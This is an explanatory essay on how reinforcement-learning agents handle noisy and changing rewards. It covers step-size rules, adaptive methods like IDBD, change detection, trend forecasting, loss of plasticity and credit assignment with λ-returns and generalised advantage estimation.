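Streaks in the noise call for a smaller step size because they make averaging less effective. If a mild spring improves the results of several batches in a row, twenty counts contain less information than twenty independent counts would, so the agent has to average over a longer period. When the correlation between successive results' noise is 0.5 and halves with each further step, τ, the factor by which correlation increases the variance of a long average, is 3, and the tuned step size falls by about 30%. This calculation overstates the effect when streaks last much longer than the agent's averaging period, because the error then levels off instead of growing with τ.

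Khodadadian also proves that, on the worst path with a given W, no method can get its total error below a certain level, even if it waits for all the results before making any estimates. This minimum grows with the noise, the number of rounds and W at the same rate as the error limit for the tuned step size. So a simple running average with the right step size is as good as any method in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

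The proof, though, covers only a single value with bell-curve noise and a known starting point, and it requires W to lie in a certain range. With 1,000 rounds and independent noise of variance 1, that range runs from 0.000016 to about 31, so the average squared move can be at most about 3% of the noise variance. Streaky noise narrows the range further. The two proved limits also differ by a factor of about 8,000. The result is therefore good evidence about how error grows with noise and drift, but it doesn't rule out methods that are much more accurate than a running average.

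The same analysis covers temporal-difference learning, where the right step size also depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, as much as 99% of the target can come from the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, so an update with step size a may close only a/100 of the gap to the true value. A step size that tracks immediate rewards well can be far too slow for long-run value. This part of the analysis assumes a simulator that can sample every state in every round, so it does not cover an agent that learns from a single stream of experience. It also assumes that the changes leave the long-run share of time spent in each state the same.

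### Why the two rules disagree

Take noise with a variance of 1 and an average squared move of 0.01 per round. The Kalman formula gives a step size of 0.095, but Khodadadian's gives 0.27, almost three times as large. The difference comes from the paths that each rule has to handle. A random walk's moves partly cancel out, so a slow estimate never falls very far behind. If the true value instead climbs by 0.1 in every round, W is the same but the moves all add up. The table shows the mean squared error on each path, measured just before a new result arrives:

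| Step size | Random walk | Steady climb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.095 (Kalman) | 0.11 | 1.16 |
| 0.27 (worst case) | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The larger step size works like insurance. It raises the error by about 70% if the value follows a random walk, and cuts it by three quarters if the value climbs steadily. Steady movement is also what makes the lower limit hold: the paths in Khodadadian's proof rise in a straight line and then fall in a straight line. (An agent could forecast the trend instead, but that brings back the risk of extrapolating luck.)

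The best rule for an agent depends on why its values are changing. Early in training, an improving policy makes the value of most states rise for long stretches. This looks more like a steady climb than a random walk, which is a reason to use larger steps than the Kalman formula gives. Once the policy has settled and only the outside world drifts, the formula's smaller step size is usually better.

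### When noise and drift are unknown

Both rules depend on the amount of noise and drift, which an agent seldom knows in advance. Khodadadian avoids this problem by running several trackers at once, with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For 1,000 rounds, the agent uses eleven trackers, with step sizes down to 1/1024. The agent's estimate is a weighted average of the trackers' estimates. After each round, the agent compares every tracker with an extra reading of the true value, and trackers with larger squared errors lose weight.

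The combined estimate's expected total error is at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty of 8B²·ln(number of trackers), where B is half the width of the range containing all the true values and extra readings. For pump counts between 0 and 100, B is 50, and the penalty averages about 48 per round over 1,000 rounds. If s were 0.01, the best fixed step size would have a squared error of about 10 per round, so the guarantee means little after 1,000 rounds. By 10,000 rounds, the penalty falls to about 5 per round. The method may do much better in practice than this limit suggests, but the paper contains no experiments.

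The extra readings are a bigger obstacle, because they must be right on average and independent of the data that the trackers learn from. This is easy enough for pumps, where the technician can set aside part of each batch. For long-run value, Khodadadian simulates a run from each state, stops it at a random time that depends on the discount factor γ, and divides the reward at that moment by 1 − γ. The result is right on average, but at γ = 0.99 it takes about 100 times as many simulator calls as an ordinary update. An agent that can make that many calls could also average the readings directly, and the paper does not show that the trackers do better.

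### Step sizes that adapt during training

Another approach is to adjust the step size using the pattern of the agent's own surprises. The best-known method of this kind is Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD, which Sutton published in 1992. For a running average, it works like this after each result:

1. Multiply the new surprise by h, a fading sum of recent changes to the estimate.
2. Add a small multiple of that product to the logarithm of the step size.
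3. Update the estimate with the new step size, then update h.

The step size grows when the surprise has the same sign as the recent changes and shrinks when it has the opposite sign. Suppose the estimate is 80, the step size is 0.1, h starts at zero and the small multiple is 0.01. A count of 70 lowers the estimate to 79 and sets h to −1. If the next count is also 70, the surprise is −9 and the step size rises to 0.109. If the next count is 90, the surprise is +11 and the step size falls to 0.090.

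This works because each surprise is uncorrelated with the next at the best step size, at least when the true value follows a random walk and the noise is independent. Several surprises in a row in the same direction suggest that the estimate is lagging, while surprises that alternate in direction suggest that it is overshooting.

Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on such a random walk for a million steps, changing the amount of drift every 50,000 steps. IDBD kept its step size close to the best value. RMSProp, a common method for scaling neural network updates, moved its step size in the wrong direction. It divides each update by the recent size of the errors, so when more drift made the errors larger, RMSProp took smaller steps, although tracking the drift required larger ones.

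RMSProp's response would have been right if the larger errors had come from noise, but an agent can't distinguish noise from drift by the size of its errors alone. Piray and Daw point out that drift makes consecutive results more alike, while noise makes them less alike. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* simulates learners that can represent only one of the two. Those that represent only drift learn faster when noise increases, and those that represent only noise learn more slowly when drift increases, which is the mistake RMSProp made.

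Streaky noise would also make IDBD adjust the step size in the wrong direction. Runs of surprises in the same direction raise the step size, but Khodadadian's analysis shows that streaky noise requires a smaller one.

IDBD can also learn a separate step size for each input. In another test, Degris and colleagues had a program predict a number from 20 inputs. Fifteen were always irrelevant, and the effects of the other five occasionally flipped between +1 and −1. IDBD learned small step sizes for the irrelevant inputs and large ones for the other five, and it performed as well as a version set up in advance with that information about which inputs were relevant. RMSProp and the similar method Adam gave all the inputs about the same step size and performed slightly worse than a single fixed step size.

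IDBD's main weakness is that someone still has to choose the small multiple that controls how fast the step size changes. When Degris and colleagues changed the effects from ±0.1 to ±10, the best value for that multiple shifted by five orders of magnitude.

Several later methods build on IDBD. *TIDBD* (2018) extends it to temporal-difference learning, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) combines it with weight decay, which shrinks learned weights slightly at every step so that the effect of old learning fades. *SwiftTD* (Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2024) adds a cap on how much a single update can change a prediction. If the inputs' step sizes together exceed the cap, the algorithm scales the update down and shrinks those step sizes for later updates.

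*Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) used the same ideas to choose actions. In its test, an agent had up to 60,000 inputs. Only two mattered, and the rest were noise whose frequency drifted over time. The reward for a correct action came four to six steps later. Over 300,000 steps, the agent came close to the best possible average reward across a wide range of settings, though it did worse as the number of noise inputs grew.

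These results are encouraging, but the problems were simple, and the researchers designed most of them to need this ability. Sutton also co-wrote the Degris, SwiftTD and Swift-Sarsa papers, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Step sizes in neural networks

In a neural network, the step size is no longer simply the share of the surprise that goes into the estimate. It scales changes to the network's internal weights, and the effect on the estimate also depends on how sensitive the estimate is to those weights. For a small update:

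change in estimate ≈ step size × G × surprise

The squared length of the gradient, G, measures how sensitive the value estimate is to changes in the network's weights. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate moves by 10% of the prediction error in a state where G is 10, but by twice the error where G is 200. The same step size can therefore move the estimate too little in one state and too far in another.

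*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by choosing the share first and dividing it by G to get the step size. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots that learned from each step once and then discarded it. In three tasks, 98% of the value updates were between 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended size. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the agent's average return was 5,513, compared with 4,898 for an earlier method, StreamAC. Without reward rescaling, the new method still scored 5,423, but StreamAC fell to 558.

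This controls the size of each update, but someone still has to choose the share, and the right share depends on noise and drift, as before. Sharifnassab and colleagues suggest learning the share during training with a method like IDBD. They also warn that a large step in a state where G is small can cause unwanted changes in other states, because all states use the same weights.

*Implicit* updates offer a simpler safeguard. They measure the surprise against the new estimate instead of the old one:

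new estimate = old estimate + b × (result − new estimate)

Solving for the new estimate gives an ordinary running average with a step size of b ÷ (1 + b). Setting b to 0.1 gives a step size of 0.091, and setting it to 9 gives 0.9. The step size is always below 1, so the estimate can never overshoot the result. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (Kim, Toulis and Laber, 2025) applies this idea to temporal-difference learning and proves that learning remains stable across a much wider range of settings. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (Kim, Cho and Laber, 2025) gives an example of why that helps. With 100 states, the standard method learned slowly at step sizes below 0.2, and its errors grew rapidly at modestly larger ones. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, and a step size of 0.9 is far too large when most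 of the variation is noise.

### Smoothing already built into deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, often relies on replay buffers, target networks and large batches, all of which slow an agent's response to new results. An engineer who reduces the step size to stop an agent from overreacting to chance results should first check how much delay these already add.

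A *replay buffer* stores past experience, and the agent learns from random samples of it. If the buffer holds the last 20 pump counts and the agent trains until its estimate settles, the estimate is their ordinary average, so each count has a weight of 5%. This filters out a lot of noise, but old counts keep their full weight until they leave the buffer. If a supplier's true average falls from 80 to 60 while a rival's stays at 65, the agent needs 16 new counts to rank the rival first. Real buffers are much larger. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent for playing Atari games, kept its last million frames.

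Replay also makes consecutive updates less alike. An agent that learns from each step as it happens makes many updates in a row from nearly the same situation, which *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) identifies as a cause of unstable learning. Replay's random samples mix experience from different times, so one lucky episode is less likely to dominate a run of updates.

A *target network* is a second, slower copy of the value network. When the agent calculates a surprise, it uses this copy to estimate the value of the next state. In many systems, the running-average rule moves the copy's weights toward the main network's weights, often with a step size of about 0.005. At that rate, the copy takes about 138 updates to absorb half of a lasting change.

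Other systems copy the whole network at intervals, as DQN did every 10,000 updates. If an agent keeps a separate value for each state and uses one-step updates, each copy lets a reward affect the estimates only one step further back. At DQN's setting, it would take 100,000 updates to reach a state ten steps earlier. A neural network can be faster because similar states share weights.

A target network only delays and dampens the spread of error from a lucky reward to earlier states. The reward still moves the main network's estimate for the state where it occurred by the full step, so an agent that picks actions with the main network can still chase lucky rewards.

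*Large batches* average the surprises from many samples before each update. Suppose an agent waits for 20 new counts and then moves its estimate halfway to their average. Its error from noise is the same as that of an agent that updates after every count with a step size of 0.033. After 20 counts, the batching agent has closed 50% of the gap to a new true value and the other agent has closed 49%, so batching gains almost nothing here over a smaller step size.

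A batch does help when its results arrive together. Averaging eight independent counts per round cuts the noise variance to an eighth, which raises s from 0.01 to 0.08 and the best step size from 0.095 to 0.25. The agent's estimates can then adjust faster and be more accurate. Batching helps much less when the results share a source of error, such as when eight pumps come from one faulty crate.

Agents can learn without most of this machinery. Sharifnassab and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning often fails without replay buffers, target networks and batches. By controlling the size of each update, they trained agents without these components that often matched methods that use replay and batches. Each update took less than a hundredth of the computation of an update in SAC, a standard method that uses replay and large batches.

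When an agent uses several of these components, their delays combine, so the step size in its settings is a poor guide to how fast it responds. A direct test is to change a reward in a simulator by a known amount and count how many steps the agent's estimate takes to move halfway to the new value. Repeating the test with noise but no real change shows how far chance alone moves the estimate.

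## Telling a real change from a run of luck

With a fixed step size, an agent gives every surprise the same weight, whether it is a single failure after months of success or the fifth failure in a row. If the agent also estimates how likely it is that its environment has changed, it can ignore ordinary bad luck and still adjust its estimates quickly when the evidence of a change is strong.

### A tool that may have broken

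Suppose an agent relies on a search tool that succeeds 90% of the time when it works and 50% of the time when it has broken. The tool now fails several times in a row. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it has broken:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if broken ÷ chance of the result if working)

Each failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Each success multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so it takes nearly three successes to cancel one failure. The answer also depends on the *prior*, the chance that the tool broke just before the streak began:

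| Failures in a row | Chance of a fault, prior 1% | Chance of a fault, prior 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 56% | 93% |

Whether the agent should switch tools depends on how reliable the alternative is. If a backup succeeds 70% of the time, the agent should switch once the chance of a fault in the main tool passes 50%, because the main tool's expected success rate is then below 70%. Reaching that point takes three failures if the prior chance of a fault is 1%, and two if it is 10%. An agent that uses the same threshold in both cases will switch away from the reliable tool too early or from the fragile one too late.

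### System neglect

People tend to use much the same rule to judge whether something has changed, even in different conditions. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked 40 people to watch a computer draw balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. The screen showed the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix of colours, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10. After each of ten draws, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

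Suppose the first two balls are blue. With a 60/40 mix and a 5% chance of a switch, the correct probability that a switch has happened is 17%. With a 90/10 mix and a 20% chance, it is about 96%. Someone who answers 60% both times overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. System neglect predicts the most overreaction where change is rare and signals are noisy, and the most underreaction where change is common and signals are clear.

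The participants' estimates fitted this pattern. They behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%. A blue ball should have multiplied their odds by 1.5 with the noisiest mix and by 9 with the clearest, but they behaved as if it multiplied them by about 2.1 and 5.5.

In another experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. They started when the correct probability of a switch averaged only 11% in the most stable and noisiest condition, but waited until it averaged 90% in the least stable and clearest one.

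Participants' errors also depended on how they had to answer. Those who gave probabilities adjusted them too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, while those who made predictions changed them 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that this is because people can adjust their last probability slightly, but can only keep or switch a prediction. An agent's value estimates and its choices could likewise err in opposite directions, so both are worth testing.

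In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu replicated the pattern while scanning participants' brains. The main experiment had 30 participants, and two control experiments had 60 more. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions followed the strength of the evidence for a change, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed people's belief that a change had happened.

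A reviewer, whose report appears with the paper, objected that other processes could produce the same behaviour. Participants treated switch chances of 1%, 5% and 10% as roughly 4%, 5% and 7%, as we would expect if they pulled each figure towards the experiment's average. They might also have avoided extreme answers. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had found the pattern in median answers and in sequences chosen so that the correct probability was the same in every condition. This is a good reply to the idea that people avoid extreme answers or make random errors, but it doesn't rule out that they pull the stated chances towards an average.

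Later work makes that explanation less likely, at least in its simplest form. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students 20 trials with a single switch chance and a single colour mix, so there was no range of conditions to average over. System neglect was somewhat weaker but still clear. (Participants could still have brought expectations from everyday life.)

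The study mainly tested whether practice helps, and it helped only modestly. Participants found out after every trial when the switch had happened, yet they earned 14.7% less than they would have by using the evidence perfectly. In the last four trials, 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the direction system neglect predicts, compared with 43 over the whole session. Most of the improvement came in the conditions with the clearest signals.

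Li and colleagues explain this with a simple rule that adds a fixed amount to the probability after a blue ball and usually subtracts a fixed amount after a red ball. With well-chosen amounts, the rule comes close to the correct answers. The best addition after a blue ball was 5 percentage points in the most stable and noisiest condition and 58 in the least stable and clearest. People improved more in conditions where the best amounts for one trial also worked on others. Where the best amounts kept changing, feedback on a single trial was a poor guide to the next. The researchers suggest pooling feedback over several trials but did not test this.

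An artificial agent could develop system neglect in training. If it learns from a mixture of stable and unstable tasks and cannot tell from its inputs which kind it faces, its best single response is a compromise that makes it overreact in the stable tasks and underreact in the unstable ones.

### Mistaking noise for drift

People in the urn experiments were told the probability of a change and the amount of noise. An agent usually has to infer both from its results. It needs both to set its step size, which should be larger when there is more drift and smaller when there is more noise.

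Suppose two suppliers' pump counts both typically change by 14 from one batch to the next. Supplier X has a noise variance of 100 and a drift variance of 1. Supplier Y has a noise variance of 50 and a drift variance of 101. The Kalman formula gives a step size of 0.095 for X and 0.73 for Y, although their counts jump around by the same amount. The pattern of the jumps is what separates them:

variance of a change = drift variance + 2 × noise variance

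correlation between successive changes = −noise variance ÷ variance of a change

The correlation is about −0.50 for X and −0.25 for Y. A lucky count is usually followed by a lower one, but a real improvement tends to last.

Slow drift is much harder to detect. The correlation between successive changes in the count is −0.4975 with drift and −0.5 without it. Comparing counts that are further apart works better, because the difference between counts 100 batches apart has a variance of 300 with drift and 200 without it. An agent with only a few dozen results therefore can't measure slow drift reliably, and needs a prior estimate of the drift from similar tasks.

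Piray and Daw use the same principle to explain two seemingly conflicting findings about how irregular results affect learning in animals. In one experiment, rats learned to expect a moderate shock after a tone. Those that then heard the tone a few times without a shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals that had received food after only half of the signals took longer to stop expecting it than animals that had received it every time. In Piray and Daw's model, a sudden break in a regular pattern looks like drift, which speeds up learning, while steady irregularity looks like noise, which slows it down.

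The slower learning can be correct. Suppose the prior chance that a tool has stopped working completely is 1%. If the tool used to succeed 90% of the time, two failures in a row are enough to make a breakdown more likely than not. If it used to succeed half the time, it takes seven.

*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* looked for people who mistake noise for real change, or the reverse. In its task, 2,532 people tracked a hidden bird from where its coins landed. On average, they learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when wind scattered the coins more. But 349 people clearly learned faster in response to wind, and 315 clearly learned more slowly in response to movement. Some may have landed in these groups by chance, since the classification relied on noisy estimates from a single session.

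### Windows and discounted averages

The simplest way to handle change is to rely less on old results. A *sliding window* averages only the most recent results, such as those from the last 100 rounds. A *discounted average* includes every result but gives older ones less weight.

In a bandit, where the agent sees results only from the option it picks, both methods need to measure a result's age in rounds, not in picks of that option. Evidence about a neglected option then fades even though no new results replace it. Many bandit algorithms add a bonus to an option's average that grows as the evidence about that option shrinks. The agent eventually tries the neglected option again, so a few unlucky results can't permanently rule out a good one.

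In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2011) analysed both methods for rewards that stay constant between sudden changes. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with always picking the option that is best at the time. With a well-chosen window, regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of changes and the number of rounds. If there are four times as many changes, the window should be about half as long. The agent therefore needs a rough estimate of how often changes happen, and if nothing ever changes, it keeps losing reward by retesting options it has already correctly rejected.

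### Detecting a change and restarting

A change detector lets the agent keep all its results until it has good evidence of a change. The agent then discards the old results and starts again. This works best when changes are rare, sudden and large.

The search tool shows the trade-off. Suppose the agent restarts its estimate whenever the tool fails a set number of times in a row:

| Failures in a row needed | Average uses before a false alarm | Average uses to detect a real fault |
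| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 30 |

An agent that uses a working tool thousands of times should expect to see several runs of three failures in a row. Such a run in a long log is much weaker evidence of a fault than one right after an update that might have broken the tool.

Counting only unbroken runs of failures discards evidence, because one success resets the count. The *cumulative sum* test, a standard method in factory quality control, instead keeps a running total of the logarithms of the factors in Bayes' rule. Each failure adds 1.61 and each success subtracts 0.59, but the total never goes below zero. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 9.3, a healthy tool causes a false alarm at most once in about 11,000 uses on average. The test detects a fault after about 18 uses, compared with 30 for the rule that requires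 four failures in a row.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the tool's success rate fell only to 80%, a test designed for that change would need about 200 uses to detect it at the same alarm level. Detectors also need data from options the agent isn't currently choosing, so bandit versions usually reserve a small share of choices for testing those options.

A learner can also restart at regular intervals, without trying to detect changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) take this approach in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, assuming only a limit on the total change in average rewards. Their worst-case regret grows as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, faster than the square root in Garivier and Moulines's result, but their result covers gradual drift as well as sudden jumps.

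### Forecasting from a trend

Windows, discounting and restarts all estimate what actions are worth now. If their value is moving steadily, these estimates lag behind. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, instead train a policy for where the trend is heading. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task.) Their method, Prognosticator, repeats these steps:

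1. Estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode. The agent reweights the recorded rewards by how likely the candidate was to take the recorded actions, relative to the policy that took them.
2. Fit a curve to those estimates over time.
3. Extend the curve to the next few episodes.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the forecast, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

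This is deliberate extrapolation. Fitting a straight line through five episodes gives a forecast for the sixth that is a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Because the first two weights are negative, lower scores in those episodes raise the forecast. A policy that would have scored 41, 45, 49, 53 and 57 gets a forecast of 61, so it beats a policy that would have scored 60 every time. But if the steady policy's last score had been 70 by luck, its forecast would have risen by 8 points and its plain average by only 2.

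The table below compares a straight-line forecast with two slower methods. It shows the mean squared error in predicting the next true value when the noise variance is 1.

| Method | No change | Steady climb of 0.1 per round | Jump of 1, ten rounds ago | Jump of 1, twenty rounds ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the last 20 results | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Running average, step size 0.095 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
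| Straight line through the last 20 results | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

A straight line fitted to recent results does far better than a plain average during a steady climb, but about four times worse when nothing changes. It also overestimates sudden jumps. Ten rounds after the true value rises by 1, the line puts the rise at 1.29. With 20 results, the line beats the average only if the true value moves by more than about 4% of the noise's standard deviation per round, and with five results the threshold is almost a third.

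Chandak and colleagues list several conditions for their method. The agent's own past actions must not cause the changes. Every policy's performance must change smoothly. The noise must be independent from one episode to the next, because a streak of luck looks just like a trend. The trend must also last through the forecast period, which past data alone can't guarantee. Price momentum, for example, meets this last condition only over some horizons.

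Prognosticator was tested on three simulations: recommending items to a user with seasonal tastes, reaching a moving goal, and setting insulin doses for a patient whose body changes over time. It was compared with one method that learns only from the newest data and another that weights all past data equally. When the environment changed, at least one version of Prognosticator had lower regret than both methods in every simulation. But in the insulin task, the basic version did no better than weighting all data equally, because its estimates of past performance were too noisy. A modified version that gives less weight to uninformative episodes did best there.

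These tests suited the method because tastes and insulin sensitivity both moved in regular cycles, and the method's curves were built from waves. The researchers also reported each algorithm's best result from 2,000 combinations of settings, a search that an agent can't run on its own future.

They also prove that the basic version's forecast is still right on average if nothing is changing and the episodes are independent. They conclude that there is little reason not to use the method when the environment might be changing. But a forecast that is right on average can still be noisy. A straight-line forecast has at least four times the noise variance of a plain average of the same results, so an agent should have some evidence of a trend before forecasting this way.

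### Pausing policy updates

An agent can also pause changes to its policy while it keeps collecting data. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, the agent forecasts what actions will be worth at the end. It moves its policy towards that forecast for part of the interval, then holds the policy fixed.

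The agent stops partway as a hedge, because it is uncertain when the change will come. Suppose a recommender predicts that a user's preference will switch from one item to another sometime this month. It loses reward before the switch if it changes its recommendations too soon, and after the switch if it changes them too late.

Lee and colleagues derive an upper limit on regret, assuming that the amount of change within an interval grows no faster than exponentially. When the environment is changing, a nonzero pause minimises the part of this limit that comes from change. When nothing is changing, the best pause in this analysis is zero, with all the available time used to improve the policy, so pausing is a poor general remedy for noise. The analysis minimises a limit on regret and not regret itself, so it doesn't prove that pausing always helps.

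In simulations of a swimming robot and a running robot with changing rewards, a method that combines forecasting with pauses in updating usually earned more reward than SAC, which updates continually. Updating throughout every interval was not always the method's best setting. Because the method also forecasts, the comparison with SAC doesn't isolate the effect of pausing. In a simpler task, forecasting alone made a large difference. After the goal moved at step 10,000, the forecasting agent found the best policy soon after step 15,000, while the agent without forecasting never found it.

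Training time creates a similar trade-off. Lee, Ding and colleagues point out in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the world keeps changing while an agent trains. In their example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. It can observe the box every second and make one policy update each time, or observe it every three seconds and make three updates each time. More observations help it predict where the box will be, while more updates improve the policy it builds on that prediction.

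### When a network can no longer adapt

An agent that correctly detects a change may still fail to learn from it, because a neural network can lose some of its ability to learn. Better statistics can't fix the resulting underreaction.

*Primacy bias* is a tendency to fit early experience so closely that later learning suffers. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) had an agent make 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps of experience. It then learned very poorly, even though the rest of its training was normal. In another test, an agent failed after making too many updates per step, but a fresh network learned well from the data that agent had collected, which showed that the old network couldn't use the information in its data. To counter this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer,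 which improved results on Atari games and simulated robots.

*Loss of plasticity* is a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two types of image. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Over time, many units stopped responding to their inputs, and the weights grew large. Continually resetting a few of the least useful units prevented most of the decline.

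A reset for primacy bias keeps the data and discards what the network learned from it, whereas a restart after a detected change discards old data because it no longer describes the world. If an engineer confuses the two problems, the agent may throw away good evidence or relearn outdated values from its buffer.

An engineer can find out which problem an agent has by training a fresh network on the same recent data. If the fresh network adapts and the old one doesn't, the old network has probably lost plasticity or overfitted to early experience. If neither adapts, the recent data may be too scarce or noisy to show a change, and a larger step size would mostly make the agent react to chance results.

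## Crediting early actions for late rewards

The longer an action's effect is delayed, the more the observed rewards also depend on unrelated chance events. An agent can wait for the full result and average over many attempts, which takes a lot of data, or judge the action earlier from its own estimates of future reward, which may be wrong. The standard methods compromise between the two. Some newer methods instead estimate which rewards the action affected and ignore the rest.

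### Why delay and noise compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step's reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add up, so the return has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One choice at the start raises the return by 0.5 on average. To detect this, the agent makes n *rollouts*, or complete attempts at the task, with each alternative and compares the average returns. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 100 ÷ n), so a difference of 0.5 equals two standard errors when

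n = 8 × variance of the return ÷ effect² = 8 × 100 ÷ 0.25 = 3,200

The agent therefore needs about 3,200 rollouts for each alternative, and even then the measured difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time. If the agent knew which single reward the choice affected, it could ignore the other 99. That would remove 99% of the variance, and 32 rollouts for each alternative would be enough.

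Halving an action's effect quadruples the number of rollouts needed to detect it. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that as tasks become more complex, each action tends to affect a smaller part of the outcome. The agent's later choices also add variance, since it can make a mistake many steps after a good first move.

### Monte Carlo and one-step learning

The workshop's pump orders form a small chain of states on which to compare the standard methods. The only reward is the final count of working pumps, and there is no discounting. The agent has a *critic*, a learned model that estimates value at each stage. In one rollout, the estimates change like this:

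| Stage reached | Critic's estimate | Surprise on reaching the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order placed | 80 | +6 |
| Delivery inspected | 86 | −3 |
| Pumps installed | 83 | 0 |
| First month over | 83 | +7 |
| Final count | 90 (actual) | |

*Monte Carlo* learning waits until the end, then moves every stage's estimate towards the actual return. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the order rises from 80 to 81. The return is a correct target on average, however inaccurate the critic is, but it is affected by all the luck between the order and the final count.

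One-step temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for the order towards the next estimate, 86, raising it to 80.6. Only chance events up to the delivery add noise to this target, but any error in the estimate of 86 biases it.

One-step learning is also slow to update early estimates when outcomes change. Suppose every estimate starts at 80 and all orders from now on end with 90 working pumps. The first order raises only the last stage's estimate, to 81. The second raises the estimate for installed pumps to 80.1. The estimate for a new order doesn't change until the fourth order, when it rises by 0.001. That estimate takes 37 orders to rise halfway from 80 to 90, compared with 7 under Monte Carlo learning. With 100 stages, one-step learning would take about 1,000 orders.

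### λ-returns and eligibility traces

Other targets fall between these two methods, using the rewards from the next n steps and then the critic's estimate. For the order, the targets for one to four steps are 86, 83, 83 and 90, where the last is the full return. The *λ-return* is a weighted average of all the targets. Each target gets λ times the weight of the one before, except the full return, which gets the remaining weight. At λ = 0.9, the weights are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and 72.9%, so the λ-return is 88.4. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

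The same number comes from adding up the surprises, with each one shrunk by λ for every step of delay:

λ-return = 80 + 6 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 7 = 88.4

This second form lets the agent learn without waiting for the end. It keeps an *eligibility trace* for each state, a number that records how recently it was there. At every step, the agent:

1. multiplies all the traces by γλ, where γ is the discount factor;
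2. adds 1 to the current state's trace;
3. observes the next surprise, and changes every state's estimate by step size × surprise × trace.

When the final surprise of +7 arrives, the order's trace is 0.9³ = 0.729, so its estimate rises by 0.51. Over the whole rollout it rises by 0.84, as it would if the agent had waited and moved a tenth of the way to the λ-return. (The two routes match exactly only if the estimates stay fixed during the rollout.)

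Traces, an old idea, suit agents that learn from each step once and then discard it, like those of Sharifnassab and colleagues. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) combines traces with a network that has a memory. On five memory tasks and on simulated robots with incomplete sensor data, this combination was competitive with a standard method that learns from large batches.

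### Generalised advantage estimation

Many agents learn a policy directly and use the critic only to judge actions. They need an *advantage*, which is how much better an action did than the policy's average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate it from the same surprises, written δ:

advantage = δ₀ + γλ·δ₁ + (γλ)²·δ₂ + …

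In the pump example, the decision to place this order gets an advantage of +8.4 at λ = 0.9, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The advantage would be +6 at λ = 0 and +10 at λ = 1. As *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the advantage is the λ-return minus the critic's current estimate. Calculating it this way is a standard part of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the most widely used methods for training policies.

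Lowering either γ or λ reduces variance, but the two introduce different biases. A discount factor γ below 1 leaves out part of an action's late effects, however accurate the critic is. A λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is wrong. This is probably why Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They also consider bias more dangerous than variance, because more data reduces variance but not bias.

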